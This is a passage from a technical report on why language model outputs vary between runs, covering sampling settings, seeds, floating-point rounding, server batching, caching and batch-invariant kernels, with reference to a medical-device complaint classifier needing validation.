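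Even human labels do not settle every case. The guidelines note that agreement among several judges increases confidence in a finding but does not prove that any one of them is right. In interpretive research, where analysts expect to read the same interview differently, some scholars would reject the comparison with human labels altogether. A drug manufacturer, however, needs a working definition of "serious" before it can set an acceptance criterion.

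Research guidelines also differ on how much to disclose. Guidelines by Navarro and colleagues for research on human-computer interaction let authors choose which prompts to report, according to how central each is to their claims. The 22 software engineering researchers prefer fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. Fuller disclosure is safer for a company facing an inspection, since the inspector may ask about a prompt that nobody thought important at the time.

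| Regime | What must repeat | What a user of a language model must show |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Performance within the bank's own thresholds; generative AI is out of scope | Controls that suit the risk, under the bank's own risk management; OCC examiners may ask about testing, variability and vendor changes |
| FDA software validation and assurance | Fulfilment of the software's requirements; no stated need for identical text | Test evidence and records in proportion to the harm a failure could cause |
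| Device process validation (ISO 13485) | Planned results, within limits set in advance | If applied by analogy: a justified sample, criteria fixed before testing, and conditions for testing again |
| FDA draft on AI evidence, January 2025 | Adequate performance in one defined role | A credibility plan matched to the model's influence and the cost of a wrong decision, with its results |
| FDA change plans for AI devices | Performance set out in the plan, after each authorised change | A description of each change and a test protocol, agreed before the change |
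| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the system's life | Declared accuracy, automatic logs and evidence that the whole system meets the duties |
| US courts | Reliable results, preferably with a known error rate | Tests of the method, its reliable application to the case, and a record of the prompt and sources |
| Software engineering research guidelines | The study's findings, as far as possible | Model version, settings, prompts, session logs, comparison with an open model and checks against human judgement |

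## Random sampling, temperature zero and fixed seeds

A manufacturer that wants the same label every time will probably start with the usual advice, which is to set the temperature to zero and, where the provider allows it, fix the seed. These settings control only the randomness that the software adds on purpose, and providers have removed them from several of the newest models.

### How the software draws a token

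Once the model has turned its scores (logits) into probabilities, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. Suppose a model classifying a complaint gives "serious" a logit of 2.00 and "not" a logit of 1.99. At a temperature of 1, "serious" has a probability of 50.25%, so it covers 0 to 0.5025, and "not" covers the rest. A random number of 0.31 selects "serious", while 0.84 selects "not".

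Lowering the temperature makes "serious" more likely, but much more slowly than people might expect:

| Temperature | Probability of "serious" | Chance that ten runs all give the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 4.4% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 99.95% |

The formula divides the gap between the two scores by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 0.01 acts like a gap of 0.1 at temperature 1, which is still tiny. For the clear complaint in the first section, where the gap is 4, a temperature of 0.1 gives "not" almost no chance of being chosen. A low temperature works like temperature zero for clear complaints but has almost no effect on the closest ones. To keep the second token's chance below one in a million, the temperature has to be less than about a fourteenth of the gap, or roughly 0.0007 for a gap of 0.01.

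Two other settings shorten the list of tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, where a top-p of 0.5 leaves only the first two. A top-k of 1, or a top-p so small that the most probable token reaches it alone, leaves only one token and so has the same effect as temperature zero.

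### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token without a random draw. For the complaint with scores of 2.00 and 1.99, it picks "serious" on every run that produces those scores. If rounding on a shared server lowered the first score by 0.02, it would pick "not" instead.

Greedy decoding also compares single tokens, not whole answers. Suppose the model gives "serious" a probability of 40%, "not" (as in "not serious") 35% and "non" (as in "non-serious") 25%. Greedy decoding outputs "serious" every time, although the two spellings of the opposite label have a combined probability of 60%. The manufacturer can avoid this by allowing only one spelling of each label.

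### What a seed repeats

A computer usually produces random numbers with a formula that starts from a seed. The numbers look random, but the same seed always gives the same sequence. With a fixed seed, the software can sample at any temperature and still repeat its draws exactly.

A fixed seed repeats the random numbers, but the probabilities can still change between runs. Suppose the first random number is 0.5024 and, at a temperature of 1, the range of random numbers that selects "serious" ends at 0.5025. The software picks "serious". If the logit of "serious" then falls from 2.000 to 1.999, the range ends at about 0.5022, and the same random number selects "not". Greedy decoding would still pick "serious", because it has the higher score. A small change in the logits can alter a greedy choice only where the top two scores nearly tie, but it can alter a seeded draw at any step where more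 than one token has a real chance and the random number falls close to a boundary. The risk at each step is small, but it adds up over a long answer.

A fixed seed can also set a hidden threshold in the complaint system. If the model writes the label first and the software restarts from the same seed for each request, every complaint gets the same first random number. Suppose the software always assigns "serious" the first part of the range from 0 to 1. If the random number is 0.20, every complaint with more than a 20% probability of "serious" gets that label. If it is 0.80, only complaints above 80% do. Replacing the seed could therefore relabel many complaints at once. The manufacturer should choose the seed before testing and put it under change control. Otherwise an employee could try one seed after another until the system passed the test.

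### Agreement rates at temperature zero

Atil and colleagues define the total agreement rate as the share of questions on which all ten runs match. They write it as TARr@10 when comparing the raw text and TARa@10 when comparing the option chosen. A single differing run makes a question count as a disagreement, so the rate falls as the number of runs rises. If a model gave its usual answer 98% of the time on every question, two runs would agree on about 96% of questions, but ten runs would all agree on only about 82%. A supplier's agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

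The table gives their results for two of the eight tasks when the prompt included worked examples. In the navigation task, the model has to determine whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point.

| Model | Navigation: same answer | Navigation: same text | College mathematics: same answer | College mathematics: same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.4% | 46.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% |
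| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 46.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 86.0% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.4% | 64.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84.8% | 50.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the most consistent model on college mathematics, but it often repeated wrong answers. Its median accuracy was 38%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

The way the models were run contributed to the variation. Atil and colleagues used all five models through other companies' services, but when they also ran Llama 3 8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, its output repeated exactly. They could only speculate about what the services did differently.

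Small inconsistencies compound when a system calls a model several times. If a complaint passed through four classification steps, each 95% stable, Atil and colleagues would expect the whole chain to perform at about 81%, before counting the classifiers' ordinary mistakes.

#### A test on financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on three jobs a bank might automate: answering questions about companies' annual reports, summarising information for clients in a fixed format, and turning requests into database queries. They ran each model on each job 16 times at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, with a fixed seed, and counted outputs as the same only if every character matched.

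At temperature zero, two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Granite 3 8B, were fully consistent on all three jobs: annual reports, queries and summaries. Llama 3.3 70B was 75% consistent on the reports and fully consistent on the other two. Mistral Medium was 56% consistent on the reports, 100% on queries and 87.5% on summaries. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, was 12.5% consistent (2 of 16 runs) on every job. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen2.5's consistency on the reports fell to 56%, while its queries and summaries stayed fully consistent.

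Khatchadourian and Franco's data don't establish their conclusions that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work and that inconsistency at larger sizes comes from the models' architecture. When all 16 runs matched, their 95% confidence interval for the true rate still went down to 80.6%, so a model with a perfect score may still vary occasionally. GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent on queries at a temperature of 0.2 (31%) than at zero (12.5%), the opposite of the expected pattern, which suggests that 16 runs are too few for fine comparisons. The study by Atil and colleagues included a small model, Llama 3 8B, whose output varied on a shared service but not on a private machine, so how a company runs a model may matter as much as the model's size.

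Their most useful advice is to keep retrieved passages in a fixed order. In their earlier runs of systems that look up documents before answering, greedy decoding had not been enough to give the same output each time, partly because the search step sometimes returned the same passages in a different order. They fixed the order with tie-breaking rules. If the complaint system showed the model similar past complaints, the manufacturer would need to do the same, because changing the order of the examples changes the input.

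#### Repeated questions at higher temperatures

Another IBM team found the opposite pattern, with larger models more consistent, but did not test temperature zero (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*). They asked each multiple-choice question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. On a general-knowledge test, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was consistent on 79% of questions at 0.3, 62% at 0.7 and 50% at 1.0. Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98%, 96% and 94%.

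The two results on model size are compatible because the studies measured different things. Pinhanez and colleagues used random sampling, so their rates depend on how strongly each model favoured one answer, and the larger models usually did so much more strongly. Khatchadourian and Franco's results at temperature zero involve no random draw, so they depend on the server's arithmetic and on the number of tokens over which a small numerical shift could change the text.

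Pinhanez and colleagues found Mixtral 8x7B consistent on 98% or 99% of questions, even with random sampling. In the Atil study, at temperature zero, its answers all matched on 85% of questions in one task and 7% in another (see the table above). The two studies used different questions, and the Pinhanez study required only nine matching answers out of ten, while the Atil study required all ten. Pinhanez and colleagues also ran the model on IBM's own hardware, asked for the letter of the answer first and generally stopped the output after three tokens. Asking the complaint system for a one-word label first might therefore improve consistency more than the temperature setting does.

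Consistent answers were often wrong. At a temperature of 0.3, the tuned Llama 3 8B was wrong on 27% of the questions it answered consistently. At 1.0, it answered fewer questions consistently, but was wrong on only 14% of them. Consistency at a higher temperature is better evidence that the model strongly favours an answer.

The nine-out-of-ten rule separates clear complaints from borderline ones better than the first section's requirement of five matching runs. At a temperature of 1, the clear complaint from that section would pass 98.7% of the time instead of about 91%, and the borderline one would pass 2.8% of the time instead of about 7%. Pinhanez and colleagues themselves call ten runs per question inefficient, though the system can stop as soon as two answers disagree with the rest.

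All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B are several generations old, so the studies' exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the underlying problem remains. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (November 2026), a study of AI agents that fix software, still lists batch-dependent output from greedy decoding as a threat to its results. The researchers repeated much of their main experiment for that reason.

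### What providers still allow

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (November 2023) introduced a seed setting that would make outputs "mostly" the same, on a best-effort basis with no guarantee. To demonstrate it, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with a seed of 123 and a temperature of 0. The five replies contained four different texts, although all five carried the same system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server's configuration. The demonstration is also weak evidence about the effect of seeds, because OpenAI lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0 when it set the seed. If temperature zero meant greedy decoding, the seed had no random draws to repeat. OpenAI has since archived the page.

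Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, tested a fixed seed in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*. It asked GPT-4o three times for a story about the start of the universe, with a seed of 42 and a temperature of 0.7. The first two replies matched, but the third differed after two sentences. Microsoft warns that determinism isn't guaranteed and that longer outputs generally vary more.

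OpenAI appears to be dropping the seed setting. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on its developer forum, a user reports that the newer of its two main interfaces has no seed setting and that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in the older one. Another user thinks the change matters little, because a seed is pointless if the model's probabilities change on every run.

#### Models that no longer take a temperature

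Temperature zero is also becoming unavailable. According to *GPT-5 models*, another thread on the forum, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rejects a temperature of 0.2 with a message that it supports only the default value of 1. GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in text before it answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature only when the user turns reasoning off.

Anthropic stopped accepting a temperature of zero with Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to 16 April 2026. From that model on, any temperature other than the default produces an error. Anthropic's *migration guide* adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models either. The rule still applies to the newest models, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k.

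Anthropic also keeps reasoning permanently on in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, although the model decides how much to do. The manufacturer therefore can't ensure that the label comes before any reasoning, as the first section recommended, and the reasoning may differ from run to run. The model might still reach the same label nearly every time, even after long reasoning, but the manufacturer could find that out only by running the same complaints repeatedly.

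Google has made a similar change. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and it plans to return an error in future generations when a request sets them. The change applies to all later Gemini releases, which should include Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October 2026.

An ignored setting is worse for a validated system than a rejected one. When Anthropic rejects a temperature of zero, the request fails and someone has to deal with it. When Google ignores it, the request succeeds, and the validation file can record a setting that never took effect. The same can happen with Claude if a company buys access through a reseller. OpenRouter silently drops the setting for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A manufacturer can check by asking for something with many good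 answers, such as a short story, twenty times at temperature zero. If the stories differ from their opening words onward, the setting probably has no effect.

Google suggests other ways to make answers more consistent, such as writing explicit rules into the system instruction, the text sent with every request. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* recommends choosing how much the model reasons and supplying a schema, a fixed format for the answer. A clear rule, such as "any report of an allergic reaction is serious", can widen the gap between the two scores, so that random sampling favors one label more strongly. A schema that allows only "serious" and "not serious" keeps the wording the same and prevents the split between "not" and "non". But if the model still gives "serious" a 45% chance, the label will change from run to run.

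A manufacturer that needs greedy decoding or a working seed can still get either by running an open model on its own servers, where no provider can withdraw the setting. It would have to do without the hosted models that no longer offer these controls, including the newest from Anthropic and Google.

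## How rounding and batching change answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes every random draw, but a manufacturer that runs an open model this way can still get two different answers to the same complaint because of rounding errors. The size of these errors depends on how the server arranges its calculations, which changes from one moment to the next.

### Why the order of additions matters

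Computers store most fractions in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, much like scientific notation. Thinking Machines illustrates the consequence with two sums, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is far too small for the computer to record in a number as large as 1e20, so adding it changes nothing and the subtraction leaves zero. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Less extreme sums show the same effect on a smaller scale. When the researchers added up the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders, they got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct one.

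A logit is the result of many layers of such sums, often with thousands of terms in each. The fewer digits the number format keeps, the more the order of addition can change the result. Scientific software often uses the 32-bit format FP32, but servers usually run language models in a 16-bit format, FP16 or BF16, to save memory and time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the three formats on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They computed 32,640 next-token choices one sequence at a time, then again in batches of 32.

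| Format | Binary digits stored after the leading one | Smallest step between logits | Shift in the gap between the top two logits, exceeded in 0.1% of cases | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |

Each binary digit lost doubles the smallest step between numbers a format can store, and the shifts in the two 16-bit formats grew in exact proportion to that step. For logits between 8 and 16, BF16 can store only multiples of 0.0625. A logit of 12.02 therefore becomes 12.00, and two tokens with slightly different scores can end up exactly tied.

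### From server load to a changed word

A server computes requests in batches because GPUs, the chips that run most language models, do many calculations at once. Batch size varies with traffic. For each operation, the server runs a small program called a kernel, which divides the additions among the GPU's cores according to the amount of work. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch may have too few sums to keep the cores busy, so the kernel splits them. For example, four cores might each add 1,000 terms of a 4,000-term sum, and a final step would then add the four subtotals. Adding the same terms in a different order can change the last digit of the rounded total.

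These differences pass through the layers to the logits. Usually the highest-scoring token stays the same, but when two labels nearly tie, as in the previous section's example, a small shift can change the answer.

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the batch it shares, and many standard kernels are not. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual kernels for matrix multiplication and for normalisation (rescaling the numbers between layers) depend on the batch size. One widely used kernel for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, does not, as long as it leaves its sums unsplit. For a fixed batch size, the standard matrix multiplication gives a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch. The content of other customers' requests therefore doesn't affect the result for a complaint, but the amount of work the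 server does alongside it can.

### Why random thread order is not the main cause

Many writers instead blame the timing of GPU threads. A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, and if each thread added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of the additions would vary at random from run to run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) both describe the problem this way.

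Thinking Machines has two objections. First, multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives bitwise identical results, even though the GPU uses floating point and many threads. Second, computing a language model's logits normally requires no kernels that add numbers in order of arrival, though such kernels exist. A server that received exactly the same requests, grouped in the same way, would produce exactly the same outputs. The outputs still look random to the complaint team because it sends one request and has no control over the others.

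Their 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt on Qwen3-235B, described in the first section, support this. The runs produced 80 different texts, each 1,000 tokens long. When the researchers switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. If random thread order had been changing results elsewhere in the calculation, some variation should have remained.

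Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used a different model. Before testing batches, they ran every sequence alone twice as a control, and no choice changed between the two runs. The flips in their table therefore come from batching, not from general unsteadiness in the hardware.

The Feynman test covers one prompt and one model on a server the researchers controlled. The broader claim that changing load explains the variation at nearly all hosted services is an inference from how such servers generally work, because commercial providers don't publish how they batch requests. The inference is strong, but a company that sees its hosted model's answers vary can't confirm the cause from outside.

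### Precision, hardware and batch size

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the set-up affects the output of greedy decoding. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on mathematics and programming problems. They tested 12 combinations of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (2 or 4) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

Precision had the largest effect. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than 90% of answers to 500 mathematics problems diverged somewhere across the configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP32 roughly doubled memory use and running time. The model's accuracy on the same problems varied far less than its text, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point in BF16. On a harder competition set, the standard deviation was 9 points, but that set has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than 3 points.

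Reasoning models varied much more than the others. On the competition problems in BF16, the standard deviation of answer length across configurations was about 9,200 tokens for the same reasoning model and about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues compared hardware and batch sizes by measuring how much the probability of the leading token varied in that one reasoning model. It usually varied more with four GPUs than with two, perhaps because the work then includes sums across chips, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. It also varied more with smaller batches than with larger ones.

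Other researchers disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues found that variation increased as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no trend from 2 to 64, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, possibly because the software added numbers in the same order for all three. The studies also made different comparisons. Yuan's team compared probabilities across hardware configurations, Fu's compared repeated runs with different neighbouring requests, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch with a solo run. Together, these studies don't show which batch size a manufacturer should choose for stability.

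Testing with only one input length can also mislead. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with 512-token inputs, their model in BF16 showed no batch effect at any of three batch sizes. With 384-token inputs, batching had no effect at a batch size of 32, but at 8 and 16 it changed the gap between the top two tokens in about 54% of steps. The cases with no effect came from the particular kernel library and GPU used. If the manufacturer tested its system only with complaints of one length, it might conclude that its server repeats perfectly when complaints of other lengths could still get different answers.

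### What token probabilities show that text does not

Comparing texts reveals a difference only after a token has changed, so it can't distinguish a complaint whose label was never in doubt from one whose two labels differed in probability by about a rounding error. Fu and colleagues therefore recorded the token probabilities. They mixed test questions with other randomly chosen questions in batches, ran each configuration 50 times, and tracked the ten most probable tokens at every step up to the first divergence. They used BF16 and four accelerators, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei.

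About 90% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% changed by as much as 5%. These overall figures are misleading, though, because most tokens in any top ten have almost no chance of being chosen, so their probabilities could change little. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed substantially, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was nearly the same for all four models and all four accelerators.

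The softmax formula explains this. The logits shifted by similar amounts everywhere, but the effect on a token's probability depends on where that probability started. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the probability p of one token by about p(1 − p) times the change in the gap. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.018 at p = 0.982. Suppose rounding lowered the logit of "serious" by 0.05 for both complaints in the first section. At a temperature of 1, the borderline complaint's probability of "serious" would fall from 45.0% to 43.8%, while the clear one's would fall from 98.20% to 98.11%.

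Rounding therefore affects random sampling too, because it slightly changes the odds of each draw. Yuan and colleagues saw the effect in averaged scores, which usually varied more between configurations in BF16 than in FP32.

Fu and colleagues also compared four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found similar shifts in all four. They concluded that models differ in stability mainly because some face more close choices or write longer answers. This is some evidence against Khatchadourian and Franco's view that inconsistency comes from the architecture of larger models, though Fu's team tested nothing close in size to the 120-billion-parameter model that Khatchadourian and Franco used as an example.

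If the complaint system's server reports the probability of each label, the manufacturer can run each complaint once, rather than dozens of times, to find those near 50%, whose labels are most at risk of changing.

### How rare flips add up

Longer answers are less likely to repeat exactly because each token is another chance for two runs to differ. As a simplification, suppose every token has the same 0.0005 chance of differing, whatever came before. The probability that two 1,000-token answers match throughout is then 0.9995^1000, or about 61%.

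Measured rates are higher. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared batched BF16 runs of five open models with a repeatable reference run. Counting only tokens up to the first difference, they found that between 0.3% and 1.3% differed from the reference. The table applies the same formula to those rates.

| Chance of a flip per token | 3-token label | 100-token reason | 1,000-token answer |
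|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.3% | 99.1% | 74% | 5% |
| 1.3% | 96.2% | 27% | 0.0002% |

The Feynman experiment fits the middle row better than the first. Its most common text appeared in 78 of 1,000 runs, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. A constant flip rate would have to be at least about 0.26% per token to produce so few matches.

But the same experiment shows that the rate isn't constant. Even at a constant 0.05% per token, about 50 of the 1,000 runs would have diverged within the first 102 tokens, yet none did. The runs first split at Feynman's birthplace, where the model could name either the borough or the city.

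Flips cluster where the top two logits are close, because rounding can reverse two tokens only if the gap between their logits is smaller than the shift it causes. In one FP16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 flips occurred where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, and only 4.3% of steps were that close. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a reasoning model in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

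Near-ties don't explain every flip. In four of the five models Chu and colleagues tested, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a distilled reasoning model, it was outside the top 50 about 10% of the time. They also found that, up to the token that flipped, the model's stored intermediate results did not drift further from the reference as the answer grew. So longer answers are at greater risk mainly because they contain more close choices, and less because rounding errors accumulate.

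Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens per answer. In most cases they plotted, the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. After that difference, the next matching stretch was usually close to zero tokens long.

A short label is steadier because rounding has only one or two chances to change it, provided the model writes the label before anything else. Even then, the average flip rate is a poor guide to any one complaint. The clear complaint has a gap of 4 between its logits, more than ten times the 0.375 that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in BF16, so its label should not flip. The borderline complaint's label could flip because its gap is only 0.2. A 0.5% flip rate across a year's complaints could mean that nearly all the labels never change while a few change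 often, and a reviewer would most want a consistent answer on those few.

### Other suspected causes

#### Routing among experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. One older theory is that requests in a batch compete for places at popular experts, so a request can get a different expert when the server is busy. A post in *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests this as a reason for GPT-4's variation. The post contains no measurements, and outsiders can't inspect GPT-4's servers.

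There is better evidence that routing magnifies rounding errors. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a tiny shift can swap one for the other, changing the layer's output by far more than a rounding error. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) passed the same text through the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. The router chose differently in about 10% of cases, and 94% of tokens were sent to a different expert in at least one layer. The gap between the two sets of token probabilities was more than twice as large as in a comparable model without experts. When they made the training software reuse the choices recorded during generation, the gap fell almost to the ordinary model's level. Because this comparison involved two different programs, it overstates how much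 one server's results would vary between runs.

*MoE Pretraining* (2026) found the same sensitivity in training. Changing how the work was divided among chips altered most routing decisions but not the quality of the finished model.

Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, is a mixture-of-experts model. Batch-invariant kernels made its outputs identical across runs, so routing added no variation of its own in that case. The result doesn't rule out variation on a server that limits how many tokens each expert can take, where tokens compete for places.

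#### Cached prefixes

The complaint system would send the same instruction ahead of every complaint, so prefix caching, which changed many of the texts in Verma's experiment, would apply to every request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of prefix caching by sending requests one at a time, which rules out effects from batching. The test covered 80 multi-step tasks in which a model calls software tools, run at temperature zero in ten combinations of model, number format and server software.

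With caching off, two runs of the whole workload matched in all 277,280 tokens and every reported probability, which is further evidence against random thread order. With caching on, between 36% and 91% of tasks diverged from the uncached run, depending on the combination. Results also differed between cached runs, in 9% to 78% of tasks. On llama.cpp, one of the two server programs, most of the variation between cached runs came from a second cache that stores whole conversations and is on by default. With that cache off, 79 of 80 tasks repeated in the combination that had varied most. The exception was the first task, which started with an empty cache on one run and a filled one on the next.

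A private server with a single user is not enough for repeatable answers. The server's output may depend on what it processed earlier, and the request contains no record of that. Compressing one 7-billion-parameter model's weights from 16 bits to four raised the share of tasks whose output differed between the cached and uncached runs from 37% to 83%. In a separate test on school mathematics, as in Verma's, overall accuracy did not detectably change.

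#### Speculative decoding

To save time, a server can use a fast method to guess the next few tokens, then have the main model check them all in one pass. In exact arithmetic, this speculative decoding gives the same text as ordinary greedy decoding. With rounding, the text can differ, because checking four tokens together involves different calculations from computing them one by one.

*FACT* (2026) compared the two methods token by token. They agreed at all 52,224 positions in FP32 but disagreed at 128 of 12,800 in BF16, and about 92% of those disagreements occurred at exact ties in the stored logits. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), which used FP16, 94% of 2,700 generations of 100 tokens matched plain greedy decoding, and every divergence occurred at a tie or near-tie.

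*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Checking four tokens at a time changed 60% of 128-token outputs from a small model in BF16, and padding, the filler that makes requests equally long, changed 68% by itself. The coarser format probably explains much of the difference, but the studies also used different models and tests. The one-token-at-a-time method was no closer to the FP32 result than the others. So when two labels are nearly tied for a complaint, neither is the numerically correct baseline for judging the other.

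#### Mixed hardware and software

A provider may run one model on several kinds of GPU, and each kind can add numbers in a different order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that A100, L40S and H100 chips computed different logits from the same input even when the server used FP32 arithmetic, although they mostly chose the same tokens. Closely related chips can match. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), variants of the A100 gave bit-identical results, while the RTX A6000 gave different ones.

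Batch-invariant server software can still give different outputs on different GPU models. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports sending the same requests to the same batch-invariant software on two GPU models of one architecture. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls, but each configuration's accuracy differed by at most one percentage point.

The program that runs the model also affects its answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared six programs on one GPU type, using greedy decoding and the same 8-billion-parameter model. Five scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on school mathematics, and the sixth, Ollama, scored 73.3%. That difference is too large to come from near-ties alone, so a manufacturer that moved its approved model to new server software would need to test it again, even if the model file were identical.

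## Software that makes the model's computation repeatable

A company that runs its own model can use software to control the rounding differences that make greedy decoding vary. Most of these programs make the server add numbers in a fixed order. Others check each answer against a repeatable calculation, or keep more digits so that rounding rarely changes a token.

### Fixing the order of additions

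Most steps in a model's calculation treat each number separately, so the batch can't affect them. Thinking Machines made the whole calculation batch-invariant by rewriting only the three operations that add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

For normalisation, the kernel always computes each sum on a single core. Some cores sit idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly. For matrix multiplication, the researchers divided the work the same way for every batch size, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on their own GPU and measured a slowdown of up to 63%. Zhao, Yang and colleagues explain in *CoRun* (2026) that some slowdown is hard to avoid because no single way of dividing the sums is fastest for both small and large batches.

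Attention is harder to make repeatable because the sum for each token runs over all the tokens before it, and the server can split up that work in different ways. It can process a long prompt all at once or in chunks, and it generates the answer one token at a time, keeping intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 entries, with 80 entries in the cache and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes three blocks and then two, while handling all 128 entries together takes four, so the additions happen in a different order. Thinking Machines solved this by moving new entries into the cache before the sum begins.

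Long attention sums also need several cores, and the usual method divides the entries into a fixed number of equal pieces. With four pieces, a server that computes token 1,000 alone makes cuts after entries 250, 500 and 750. If it processes the first 1,200 tokens of a prompt together, the cuts fall after entries 300, 600 and 900, so token 1,000 gets different subtotals. Using pieces of a fixed size avoids this. With 256 entries per piece, the sum for token 1,000 is always split into three full pieces and one of 232.

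How a server cuts up prompts matters for the same reason. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the new kernels to SGLang, a free program for serving open models. The developers also had to make SGLang cut long prompts only at multiples of the piece size, because it had previously cut them wherever a chunk was full.

### Checking the answer and redoing the part that differs

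LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, then checks them by running the model over them again in a pass of fixed size, which makes the check repeatable. If the tokens differ, the server keeps those before the first difference, takes the next token from the check and continues from there.

Suppose the server drafts "the patient reported mild dizziness" and the checking pass gives "dizziness" where the draft has "mild". The server keeps "the patient reported", adds "dizziness" and discards the rest of the draft. It releases only tokens that the checking pass has confirmed or supplied, so the final text is the same even if the draft varies. It also replaces the draft's cached results with those from the checking pass, because small differences in the cached results could change a later token.

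Checking takes little compute because the server can process many known tokens at once, and more than half of requests needed no correction. A longer window checks more tokens at once, but the server must discard every token after the first difference. It recomputed about 7% of its tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46% with 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short windows from several requests together.

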